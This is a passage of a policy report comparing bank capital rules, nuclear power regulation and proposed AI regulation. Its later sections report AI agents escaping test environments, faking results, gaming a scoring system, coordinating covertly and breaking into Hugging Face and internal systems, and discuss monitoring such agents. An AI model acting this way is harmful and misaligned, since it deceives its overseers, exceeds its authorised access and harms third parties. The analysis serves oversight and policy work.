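Borrowers can also go to lenders that bank rules do not cover, such as mortgage companies and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. *Loosening the Reins*, an alert from the law firm Duane Morris, attributes these lenders' growing market share to tighter rules. It does not measure the effect, but others have tried to.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied Britain from 1998 to 2007, when the regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank. British banks lent less when their requirements rose. Branches of foreign banks, which the British requirements did not cover, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction. Buchak and colleagues (2018) found that the share of American mortgages from non-bank lenders nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Using a model, they attributed about 60% of the growth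 to regulation, including rules other than capital requirements, and 30% to technology. The regulation estimate depends on how well the model separates the two causes.

When lending moves from banks to other lenders, part of the benefit of capital rules can be lost because the risk may return to the banks. In 2013 American regulators warned banks against lending to companies already deep in debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks cut back and other lenders took over much of the business, but those lenders also borrowed more from banks. Capital rules can encourage banks to fund other lenders in this way. At a 10% requirement, a bank needs $10 of capital for an ordinary $100 business loan, but only $2 if it lends the $100 to a private credit fund through a structure that lets the loan count at 20% of its value.

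The lower requirement makes some sense, because the fund's investors lose money before the bank does. Investors in many private credit funds also cannot withdraw quickly, which makes the funds less prone to runs than banks. Moving lending to such a fund could therefore make the financial system safer, though moving it to a lender that relies on short-term borrowing is more dangerous.

In the formula, raising capital from 10% to 11% cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth about 0.25% of GDP with the middle estimate of damage. If riskier lending outside the banks adds back 0.3 points, the benefit falls to 0.06%, less than the rule's 0.09% cost. The cost would fall too, since borrowers who find another lender lose less, but nobody can measure either change well.

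### The 2023 failures as evidence

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic were three of the four largest bank failures in American history, though Tarullo notes that none was among the country's ten largest banks at the time. People who want stricter rules and people who want looser ones both cite these failures.

The three large bank failures of 2023 support the case for stricter rules because they showed that official capital could greatly overstate a bank's strength, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators protected all depositors there and at Signature because they feared that the panic would spread. The FDIC first estimated that the three failures would cost its insurance fund about $35 billion.

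One argument against a general increase in capital requirements is that 20% more capital would have given Silicon Valley Bank another $3 billion, just enough to bring its capital up to zero with its bonds valued at market prices. That would have done little to reassure its depositors. The largest banks also gained deposits during the panic, and no deep recession followed, which is some evidence that the rules adopted after 2008 had strengthened the core of the system. But the government's guarantee makes it hard to know what would have happened without it.

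The failures are therefore stronger evidence for measuring capital better than for requiring more of it. In March 2026 regulators proposed that more large banks count gains and losses on unsold bonds in their capital, but only for bonds labelled as available for sale. Silicon Valley Bank had put most of its bonds in another category, so the rule would have counted only about $2.5 billion of its roughly $18 billion in losses. First Republic's losses were mostly on mortgages, which the rule would not cover.

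### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

That proposal is part of a wider relaxation of American capital rules. In November 2025 regulators eased the largest banks' leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve completed its changes to the stress test. The Fed will average results over two years and ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

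The remaining changes are three proposals from March 2026. One would adopt the last parts of Basel III, the international agreement that followed the 2008 crisis, and let the largest banks calculate their capital requirement once instead of twice. Another would lower requirements for ordinary lending at most other banks. The third would reduce the extra capital that the largest banks must hold because their failure could damage the whole financial system.

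Together with the stress test changes, the proposals would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8%, whereas regulators under President Biden proposed a 19% increase (Roland, 2026, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported on 2 December that Bowman expected to complete the rules before the end of the year.

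In *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the regulators argue that experience has shown how to match capital more closely to risk, and that banks would still have far more capital than before 2008. They also want to remove rules that discourage banks from making mortgages. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the changes to draw banks back into mortgage lending, which would reverse some of the shift to other lenders.

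Michael Barr, who led the earlier attempt to raise capital requirements, cast the Federal Reserve board's only vote against the proposals. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), he calculates that, with the new leverage ratio, requirements for the largest banks would fall by 6%, or $60 billion. He counts more than 20 important ways the plan is weaker than the international agreement, and fears that other countries will weaken their rules in response.

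Barr's best example is the surcharge. The Federal Reserve had intended banks' use of short-term funding, which can disappear in a panic, to make up 20% of the score that determines it. Banks relied on such funding more than expected, so it made up about 30%, and the proposal would reduce its weight to restore the 20%. He argues that the higher share shows a bigger danger than the board first thought. That seems right, because a measure of risk should rise when the risk rises.

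The two sides could disagree about the whole package in good faith, because the Basel Committee's figures suggest that its effect depends on how much lasting damage crises do. For a bank with a requirement of 11%, a 4.8% cut is about half a percentage point. With the middle estimate of crisis damage, that would cost the economy about 0.08% of GDP a year, or $24 billion, after counting the benefit of cheaper credit. If crises do no lasting damage, it would produce a very small gain. But the Federal Reserve has also cut its supervisory staff. Supervision seems to reduce banks' risk, so loosening supervision and capital rules together is harder to defend than loosening either alone.

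### Using the formula for AI

The Basel Committee drew on lists of 24 to 34 banking crises since 1985, and its estimate of the best capital ratio still rose from 10% to at least 15% when it changed one assumption. An AI regulator has no past disasters to count, so it would have to guess how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do, and how much a rule would reduce the danger.

An AI regulator could still use the formula backwards, to find how much a rule would have to reduce the risk of disaster to justify its cost. Suppose a licensing system costs developers and their customers $10 billion a year. To justify that cost by preventing a $1 trillion disaster, it must reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by at least one percentage point, which is impossible if the chance is already below 1%. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a reduction of a tenth of a point is enough. An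 incident reporting system that costs $50 million a year needs to reduce the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by only 0.005 points. People who disagree about the odds of disaster may therefore still agree on the cheaper rules.

This formula does not work for human extinction. If the loss is treated as infinite, every rule that reduces the risk even slightly is worth its cost, so the formula gives no way to choose between rules.

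An AI regulator should also subtract from the benefit of its rules any danger that merely moves elsewhere, as with bank lending. For example, strict rules for the leading developers could drive risky customers to a model whose weights anyone can download. The regulator should publish its result for high and low estimates of the damage and of how many customers would move, so that critics can see which assumption the result depends on.

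## Costs and benefits: nuclear power regulation

Nobody has calculated the best level of nuclear regulation the way economists have tried to for bank capital. American reactors became far more expensive while regulators tightened the rules, but builders had other problems in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase regulation caused. The worst accidents are so rare that a good safety record is weak evidence that reactors are safe. Countries that do without reactors have also usually burned more coal or gas, which causes deaths from air pollution even in normal operation.

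### What reactors have cost

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the company built it in one night and so paid no interest. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives this figure for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built.

In 2010 dollars, American reactors begun in 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those begun around 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident cost $1,800 to $2,500. Some still under construction at the time of the accident ended up costing more than $10,000. In South Korea, costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. Lovering and colleagues conclude that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Two of them worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours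 nuclear power. The institute's *Not Dead Yet* credits South Korea and China with repeatedly building the same mature designs.

*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that overnight costs leave out interest. The omission matters because delay is one of the main ways regulation can raise costs. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years at 7% interest, the finished plant costs about $5.9 billion. If the work takes ten years, the plant costs about $7.1 billion, although its overnight cost is the same.

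Koomey and colleagues also say the study uses data selectively and ignores problems with the French figures. The South Korean figures have a weakness too, because they came from the state-owned company that builds the reactors. In 2012 and 2013 South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety documents for thousands of parts, so weak checking may explain some of the savings. The comparison shows that costs need not rise as they did in the United States, but not how much regulation affected them, since South Korea also had a single customer, few designs and a steady building programme.

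The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, were supposed to cost about $14 billion and start running in 2016 and 2017. They started in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $35 billion, or about $16,000 per kilowatt including interest. Regulation caused some of the delay and extra cost. In 2009, for example, the NRC began requiring designers to analyse what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant, and Westinghouse had to redesign the building around the reactor. But the builders also started before the detailed design was complete, received badly made prefabricated sections, and had to carry on after Westinghouse went bankrupt.

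### Where the extra money went

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used five decades of American data to estimate how much each cause contributed to rising construction costs. It found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, whereas in most industries experience makes products cheaper. Van Doren's review of the study, *Nuclear Power*, reports that costs more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled.

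More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the thick structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute only part of that to safety regulations. In recent projects, workers' productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. MIT News's summary of the study describes changes in safety rules as one of many factors.

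These categories overlap, so regulation may have caused some of the soft costs. A company may hire a supervisor to document that every weld meets an NRC requirement, and a crew that waits two days for an inspector has low productivity. But crews also waited for drawings and tools because managers had planned badly. The study gives good reason to think that relaxing safety rules alone would not make American reactors cheap, but it does not establish how much regulation added to the total cost.

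### Rules that accumulate

Critics of the NRC complain of regulatory ratcheting, in which regulators add requirements after each accident or discovery but rarely remove any. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, claimed that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel needed for a plant of a given size by 41% and the electrical cable by 36%.

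Each requirement can be sensible. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC then required plants to separate or protect important cables so that one fire could not destroy them all. An official who later removed such a rule would get the blame for the next fire, while few people would notice the money saved.

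Ratcheting costs more when new requirements arrive during construction. A second cable route is cheap to add to a drawing, but once the concrete is finished, builders may have to cut through it while the rest of the crew waits and interest accrues. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued more than 100 new requirements while dozens of reactors were still under construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes much of the sharp rise in those plants' costs to the resulting delays.

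The NRC's backfit rule is supposed to restrain this. Before requiring a change to a plant it has already approved, the agency normally has to show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the gain justifies the cost. It can ignore cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if the plant is breaking an existing requirement.

The result of the cost test depends on how likely an accident is. Take a $20 million device that would prevent $10 billion of damage in half of all core damage accidents, at a reactor with 20 years left to run. With the plants' own average estimate of one accident in 20,000 years, the expected benefit is:

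20 × 1/20,000 × 1/2 × $10 billion = $5 million

The device fails the test, but it passes with the rate of three in 10,000 per year that Siu and colleagues derived from the accident record, because the benefit is then $30 million.

A similar dispute arose after Fukushima, when NRC staff wanted filters on the emergency vents of about 30 American reactors similar in design to Fukushima's. The filters would have cost roughly $15 million per reactor, more than the calculated benefits. The staff argued that the calculation left out some advantages, but the commissioners never required the filters.

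The backfit rule came too late to control the costs of the 1970s. A weaker version existed from 1970, but the NRC rarely used it. The NRC adopted the present version only in the 1980s, after companies had begun the last reactors of that generation. The rule also does not address old requirements that are no longer useful. In January 2026 the NRC tried to deal with those by giving some regulations conditional expiry dates, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) describes.

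### A good but short safety record

Nobody has shown that radiation from an American commercial reactor has killed a member of the public. Even at Three Mile Island, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

Reactors also compare well with other power stations on deaths from accidents and air pollution. The research group Our World in Data has estimated these deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. The last column is based on the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, which is about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.

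| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for one large reactor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of eventual deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, but the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths, near the top of the range, would raise the figure only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. The coal figure comes from older European studies, and a modern plant with good filters kills fewer people.

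The table shows that regulated nuclear power has been much safer than coal and gas, but it does not show that strict regulation made it safe. Chernobyl had an unstable reactor design, no Western-style containment building and no independent regulator. This suggests that design and oversight matter, but one disaster cannot show which American rules were worth their cost.

The record is also too short to show how likely a rare disaster is. American reactors of the usual type had run for about 3,840 reactor-years without a large release of radioactivity. If the true rate were one in 1,280 per reactor per year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no large release in that time. The record alone therefore does not rule out either that rate or the NRC's target of one in 100,000. The country's 94 reactors would have a large release about every 14 years at the higher rate and about every 1,000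 years at the NRC's target.

### Plants closed early or never built

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany quickly closed eight of its 17 reactors and decided to phase out the rest. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that was the value of lives lost to air pollution.

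Their 2019 draft gave a higher figure of about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) publicised the draft's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, and people still quote that figure. The published range is better to use.

A simple calculation supports the study's conclusion that the closures cost more than they were worth. If a disaster would cost €500 billion, closing ten reactors at a total cost of €3 billion a year was worthwhile only if each had at least a 6 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year. That is twice the rate of core damage that Siu and colleagues derived from the American record, and most core damage would not cause a disaster on that scale. However, Germany's phase-out was a political decision to close working plants, so it isn't evidence of what ordinary safety rules cost.

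The harm from not building more plants is much harder to estimate. In a 2017 paper, Peter Lang assumed that the falling costs and rapid growth of the 1960s would have continued, and concluded that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide. His conclusion is far too confident, because manufacturers had sold some of the early American plants at a loss to win customers, and growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. American utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident.

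A narrower version of the argument is convincing. A new requirement that removes a one in 20,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people saves an average of 0.05 lives a year. If it also makes a planned reactor too expensive and the utility builds a gas plant instead, the table's figures imply about 22 more deaths a year. Regulators should count such deaths, but only when there is good evidence that the requirement would stop the reactor and that fossil fuels would replace it.

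### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with bipartisan support in 2024. It reduced the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and directed the NRC to license new reactors more efficiently. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it also requires the agency to finish public licensing hearings within two years of accepting an application.

President Trump went further in May 2025. His executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. It also gave the agency 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish rewriting its rules, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

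In March 2026 the NRC said it was on target to meet the executive order's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the NRC had scheduled several of the most important rules for early 2027. One is the 553-page licensing proposal that Patel (2026) covers in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

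| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Completed in January | Some rules lapse unless the NRC renews them |
| New licensing route (Part 53) | Completed in March | Covers all reactor types and relies more on estimates of risk |
| Mandatory hearings | In effect since May | The NRC has more choice over how to hold them |
| Data from government reactors | Completed in October | Applicants can reuse results from Energy and Defense Department projects |
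| Contested hearings | Applies to cases announced from 3 December | Sets deadlines, with an 18-month schedule for most complex cases |
| Safety advisory committee | Due in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive | Limits independent experts mainly to the reviews that the law requires |
| Radiation limits, main licensing rules, small reactors, environmental reviews | Planned for January and February 2027 | Not final |

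The NRC softened some of these changes after public comments. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency dropped a plan to limit which non-lawyers could represent a reactor's opponents. Congress may make further changes. In November 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the NRC skip the hearing on certain applications if nobody affected requests one (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

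Another order let test reactors bypass the NRC by having the Energy Department authorise them. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new small designs that achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in 2026, five of them in the department's pilot programmes and two at a government research centre. Some companies reached that point less than a year after starting construction. But these were brief physics tests, which provide little evidence about the safety or cost of running a power station for decades.

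### The dispute over the reforms

Supporters argue that the old process was slow and expensive without being safer. The NRC expects the new licensing route to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. The NRC completed its technical review of TerraPower's plant in less than 18 months but approved construction about 22 months after accepting the application, so it would have to work faster to meet the order's deadline. The order requires only a decision, which can be a refusal.

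Some of the changes seem to save little compared with the protection they remove. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that narrowing the advisory committee's work would save about $390,000 a year. A large reactor earns that in roughly eight hours. The committee's chairman supports the change, but the NRC would lose its regular outside review of safety research while licensing unfamiliar designs.

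The agency also has fewer people to meet the deadlines. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, commissioner Bradley Crowell says the agency has lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Cutting staff and shortening reviews at the same time makes reviewers more likely to miss something.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the companies' demand for electricity is being used to justify weaker nuclear safety rules. By their account, AI companies want between five and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. Fifty gigawatts would take about 50 large reactors, more than half as many as the United States now has, and a large reactor often takes ten to 20 years to develop. Weaker rules would therefore bring risks without delivering the power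 in time.

Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that the NRC has lost independence because a February 2025 order gave the White House budget office control over its rulemaking. They object that the 18-month limit applies even to designs with no safety record. And they see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that are meant to supply them.

These are serious objections, but AI explains only part of the reform effort. The ADVANCE Act came first and had wide support for other reasons, including climate change and competition with China and Russia.

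The most technical disagreement is about small doses of radiation. The NRC assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. If a million people each received one millisievert, about a third of what an average person gets from nature in a year, this assumption implies about 50 deaths from cancer, while a threshold above that dose would imply none. No study could settle this directly, because about 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway.

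The 2025 order calls the no-threshold assumption unscientific and asks the NRC to reconsider it, along with the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies still support the assumption and that its critics have no better-supported alternative. They seem right about the science, but the assumption alone does not determine how much to spend on avoiding tiny doses. The NRC could keep it and still stop requiring precautions whose cost is far out of proportion to the few deaths they are likely to prevent.

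### Two lessons for AI

Both sides of the argument about AI cite nuclear power as a warning. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls the obstruction of nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and he opposes similar caution about AI. Guerra and Khlaaf draw nearly the opposite lesson, fearing that a lack of safety could cause lasting public distrust and hold back nuclear power itself.

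Germany's phase-out of nuclear power shows that acting on fear can do more harm than the danger itself. But the Fukushima accident in Japan set off that fear, so stronger safety measures there might have kept German reactors open. Germany's own strict regulation was not enough to keep nuclear power acceptable to the public. In the United States, which has had no serious accident since 1979, Gallup found that support for nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, though worries about energy supply and climate probably helped too.

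The evidence is strongest against closing working reactors when coal will replace them, and against changing requirements during construction without an urgent reason. The evidence that regulation alone made American reactors expensive is much weaker. The evidence also can't show that regulators could safely relax the rules meant to guard against the worst accidents.

An AI regulator could avoid some of the costs of ratcheting without accepting a lower standard. It could publish the requirements for a large training run before the run begins, and change them during the run only if it finds a serious danger or can show that the extra safety justifies the cost. It could also review each requirement every few years and have an independent body check any proposal to remove one. When a rule would delay a useful model, the regulator should ask what people would use in the meantime. A delay does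 little harm if the existing tool is almost as good, but people could die if the new model would have helped doctors catch a disease they now miss.

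## Testing whether the model carries over to AI developers

A regulatory tool that worked for reactors, banks or cars will work for AI only if the reasons it worked still hold. To test a comparison, a designer can identify the feature that made the tool work and then check whether AI has it. Resident inspectors, for example, are useful at nuclear plants because a plant stays in one place, its equipment leaves records, and the operator has to let them in. Other similarities, such as the fact that reactors and AI both frighten people, matter much less.

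In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal published a plan for a National AI Charter Act, which would apply the bank charter model to AI companies. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). A new authority would supervise the companies, but it could grant charters only to those worth less than $1 billion. Congress would have to approve charters for larger companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and every charter would need renewal after ten years.

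Bank charters work because an expert agency applies the same criteria to every applicant and examines the bank afterwards. Jayapal's authority could examine AI developers. But under Jayapal's plan the most powerful developers would also depend on votes in Congress, which no bank now needs. The country's early experience with such votes was poor. In 1832, an election year, President Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank of the United States. The plan also doesn't define an AI company, whereas a bank is easy to recognise because it takes deposits.

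### What researchers have done with the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These cover the early years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while Hiroshima left little doubt about the atomic bomb.

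Hatz replies that researchers mostly compare AI with nuclear technology in ways that don't require the two to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, and cite bold plans from the 1940s so that people will consider bold plans now. One of those plans, the Baruch Plan, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It failed, and according to one work she reviews, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

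She is right that a failed comparison can be instructive. But her defence does little to help someone who wants to copy a licence or an inspection programme, because copying requires the relevant features to match. She finds the work on domestic safety rules quite optimistic about this. One proposal in that group would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, as in nuclear safety. AI developers cannot yet do this well, because they lack the failure records that reactor operators have.

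The review also notes that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check which decisions made the difference. Comparing three industries helps a little. Nuclear operators, banks and carmakers have very different products, yet all must report certain problems to a regulator. A tool that has lasted in such different industries is safer to copy than one that only a single industry uses.

### Eight features

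The table applies the test to features that several of the tools depend on. "Yes" means the feature is present and helps the regulator.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Banks | Cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, visible firms | Yes: 94 reactors at known sites | Partly: thousands of banks, but taking deposits is hard to hide | Yes: large factories and public sales | Mostly: a handful of firms with huge data centres |
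| Harm large enough to justify the cost | Yes: Fukushima cost the public over $90 billion | Yes: a crisis can reduce output for years | Yes: tens of thousands of deaths a year | Probably: the possible harm is enormous, but experts disagree about the odds |
| Accidents frequent enough to learn from | Partly: minor faults are common and meltdowns rare | Partly: a typical country has a crisis every 20 to 25 years | Yes: crashes happen every day | Partly: small incidents are common, but there has been no disaster |
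| Little danger before operation or sale | Yes: a reactor without fuel cannot melt down | Yes: a bank without depositors cannot suffer a run | Mostly: prototypes endanger few people | No: a model can act on computers during training and testing |
| Product hard to copy or steal | Yes: a reactor is a building, and guards protect its fuel | Yes: a robber gets money, not a working bank | Yes: a thief gets one car | No: a stolen copy works as well as the original |
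| Few substitutes outside the rules | Partly: gas plants can replace reactors | Partly: borrowers can go to lenders outside bank rules | Yes: imported cars must meet the same standards | No: customers can download models from abroad |
| Experts willing to work for the state | Mostly: the Navy and national laboratories train many | Mostly: agencies train their own examiners | Mostly: many engineers can run the tests | Not enough: developers compete for the same people and pay more |
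| A regulator able to compel | Yes: the NRC can close a reactor | Yes: officials can take over a bank | Yes: NHTSA can order a recall | Partly: the EU can, but US officials rely on laws written for other purposes |

The small number of frontier developers is the best reason to expect that licensing and supervision could work. Belfield argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies because frontier training needs so much expensive equipment. He also finds the supply chain for AI chips more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. Each nuclear good restricted by international export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

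Control over chips helps only if governments use it consistently. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of the main chip involved. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department tried to stop this in November. Chips are also harder for inspectors to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

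Accidents are better documented than one might expect for such a new industry. A May 2026 METR report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, faking results or hiding what they had done (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). These incidents are enough to look for common causes, much as nuclear operators study minor faults, but not to calculate accident rates, because the companies took part voluntarily and the count doesn't show how much they used the agents.

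AI differs most from the other industries in how early the danger begins. The NRC can wait until a reactor is finished before deciding whether the operator may load fuel, because an unfinished reactor contains no radioactive material that could escape. An AI developer has a working model months before it has a product to sell, and may never sell the model at all, so a licence required only at release could come after the danger has begun.

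Secrecy matters more for the same reason. Citing a five-level scale of computer security, Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is now stealing American models. Licensing rules wouldn't stop a thief from using a stolen model, and nobody could recall the copy. Nuclear rules on posting guards, vetting staff and protecting material therefore seem worth copying early, even though AI models are very different from uranium.

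Foreign models and models that anyone can download are a harder problem. Border checks can keep out cars that fail American standards but not downloaded files. Rules for American developers would still reduce the danger from the most capable models while those developers stayed ahead, but would do less as others caught up. Customers might switch before then if the rules made American models much worse to use, just as borrowers have moved to lenders that bank rules don't cover.

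### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could solve computer security problems, some of which were impossible, when the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents looked for ways to make the automated scoring system accept false answers, and that the attack became part of that effort.

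OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated a several-day attack through an unauthorised shared message board. Mother Jones reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 coordinated their activities.

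The agents had already been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They also got into a group of computers inside OpenAI and obtained keys and credentials, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. In its own report, OpenAI calls the episode the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

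OpenAI allowed an outside investigation but set the terms. It let three researchers, two from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, into its offices for a few days. They could investigate only the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report covers the whole two months, but in less depth.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The investigators noticed no cases of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. An AI regulator would need ways to check such work, such as having people examine a random sample of the records or using another developer's models.

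### What the three regimes might have changed

No public regulator had a reactor inspector's or bank examiner's powers at OpenAI, so any answer about whether such oversight would work there is inference. However, the breach shows that the popular idea of testing models before public release is not a sufficient safeguard, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the model internally.

The NRC's practice of checking a finished plant before it may load fuel suggests a better approach. Before OpenAI ran dangerous security tests, a regulator could have required outsiders to try to break the isolation around the agents. The outsiders would have had to attack the computer systems themselves as well as check the agents' behaviour, because models can sometimes recognise tests. This would probably have helped, since OpenAI's own exercise in September exposed real flaws. But nobody knows whether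 an exercise in the spring would have found the flaws that mattered in July.

An inspector inside the company might have noticed something during those two months, but inspectors at Davis-Besse saw several signs of corrosion and did not connect them. OpenAI also had far too much material for a few people to read. Inspectors could have done more good by checking the company's alarms, for example by asking OpenAI to show that its monitoring would detect messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. Bank examiners already test a bank's controls in this way instead of reviewing every transaction.

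Agents had escaped from test environments at more than one AI company before July. If the companies had reported every escape to a regulator, as carmakers report defects, the regulator might have warned the whole industry. But the warning would have depended on companies recognising what had happened, and OpenAI had not.

The regimes would have made the clearest difference after the breach. An official investigator could have set the scope of the inquiry, examined the full two months and demanded documents that OpenAI preferred to withhold. METR wants outside experts to have access to run the models involved and study their training data, because the cause may lie in how the company trained them.

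Hugging Face could sue for its losses, and OpenAI could afford to pay. Bank-style capital requirements and compulsory insurance would therefore have added little in this case, though they matter for much larger accidents.

Existing proposals would have covered the breach unevenly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a break-in at one company would probably not qualify. The bill's requirements for incident reports and independent audits would have been more useful, because they would have given officials a reason to act before there was an emergency.

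### Is existing law enough?

People who oppose a new regime can point out, as Lina Khan does, that hacking is already a crime and that makers of defective products already pay damages. Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, adds that prosecutors investigate even when a suspect claims to have meant no harm. Relying on existing law requires no new agency that the industry might capture, and courts can force companies to hand over evidence.

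A lawsuit needs someone who knows about the harm, but OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for two months. Hacking laws also generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts against its developer's wishes. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable if an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that the bill would leave state law in place. That would strengthen the case for relying on courts, although a company still could not pay damages beyond what it owns.

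Khan herself does not think existing law is enough, and she praised Jayapal's plan, as Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports.

### Should one agency cover all of technology?

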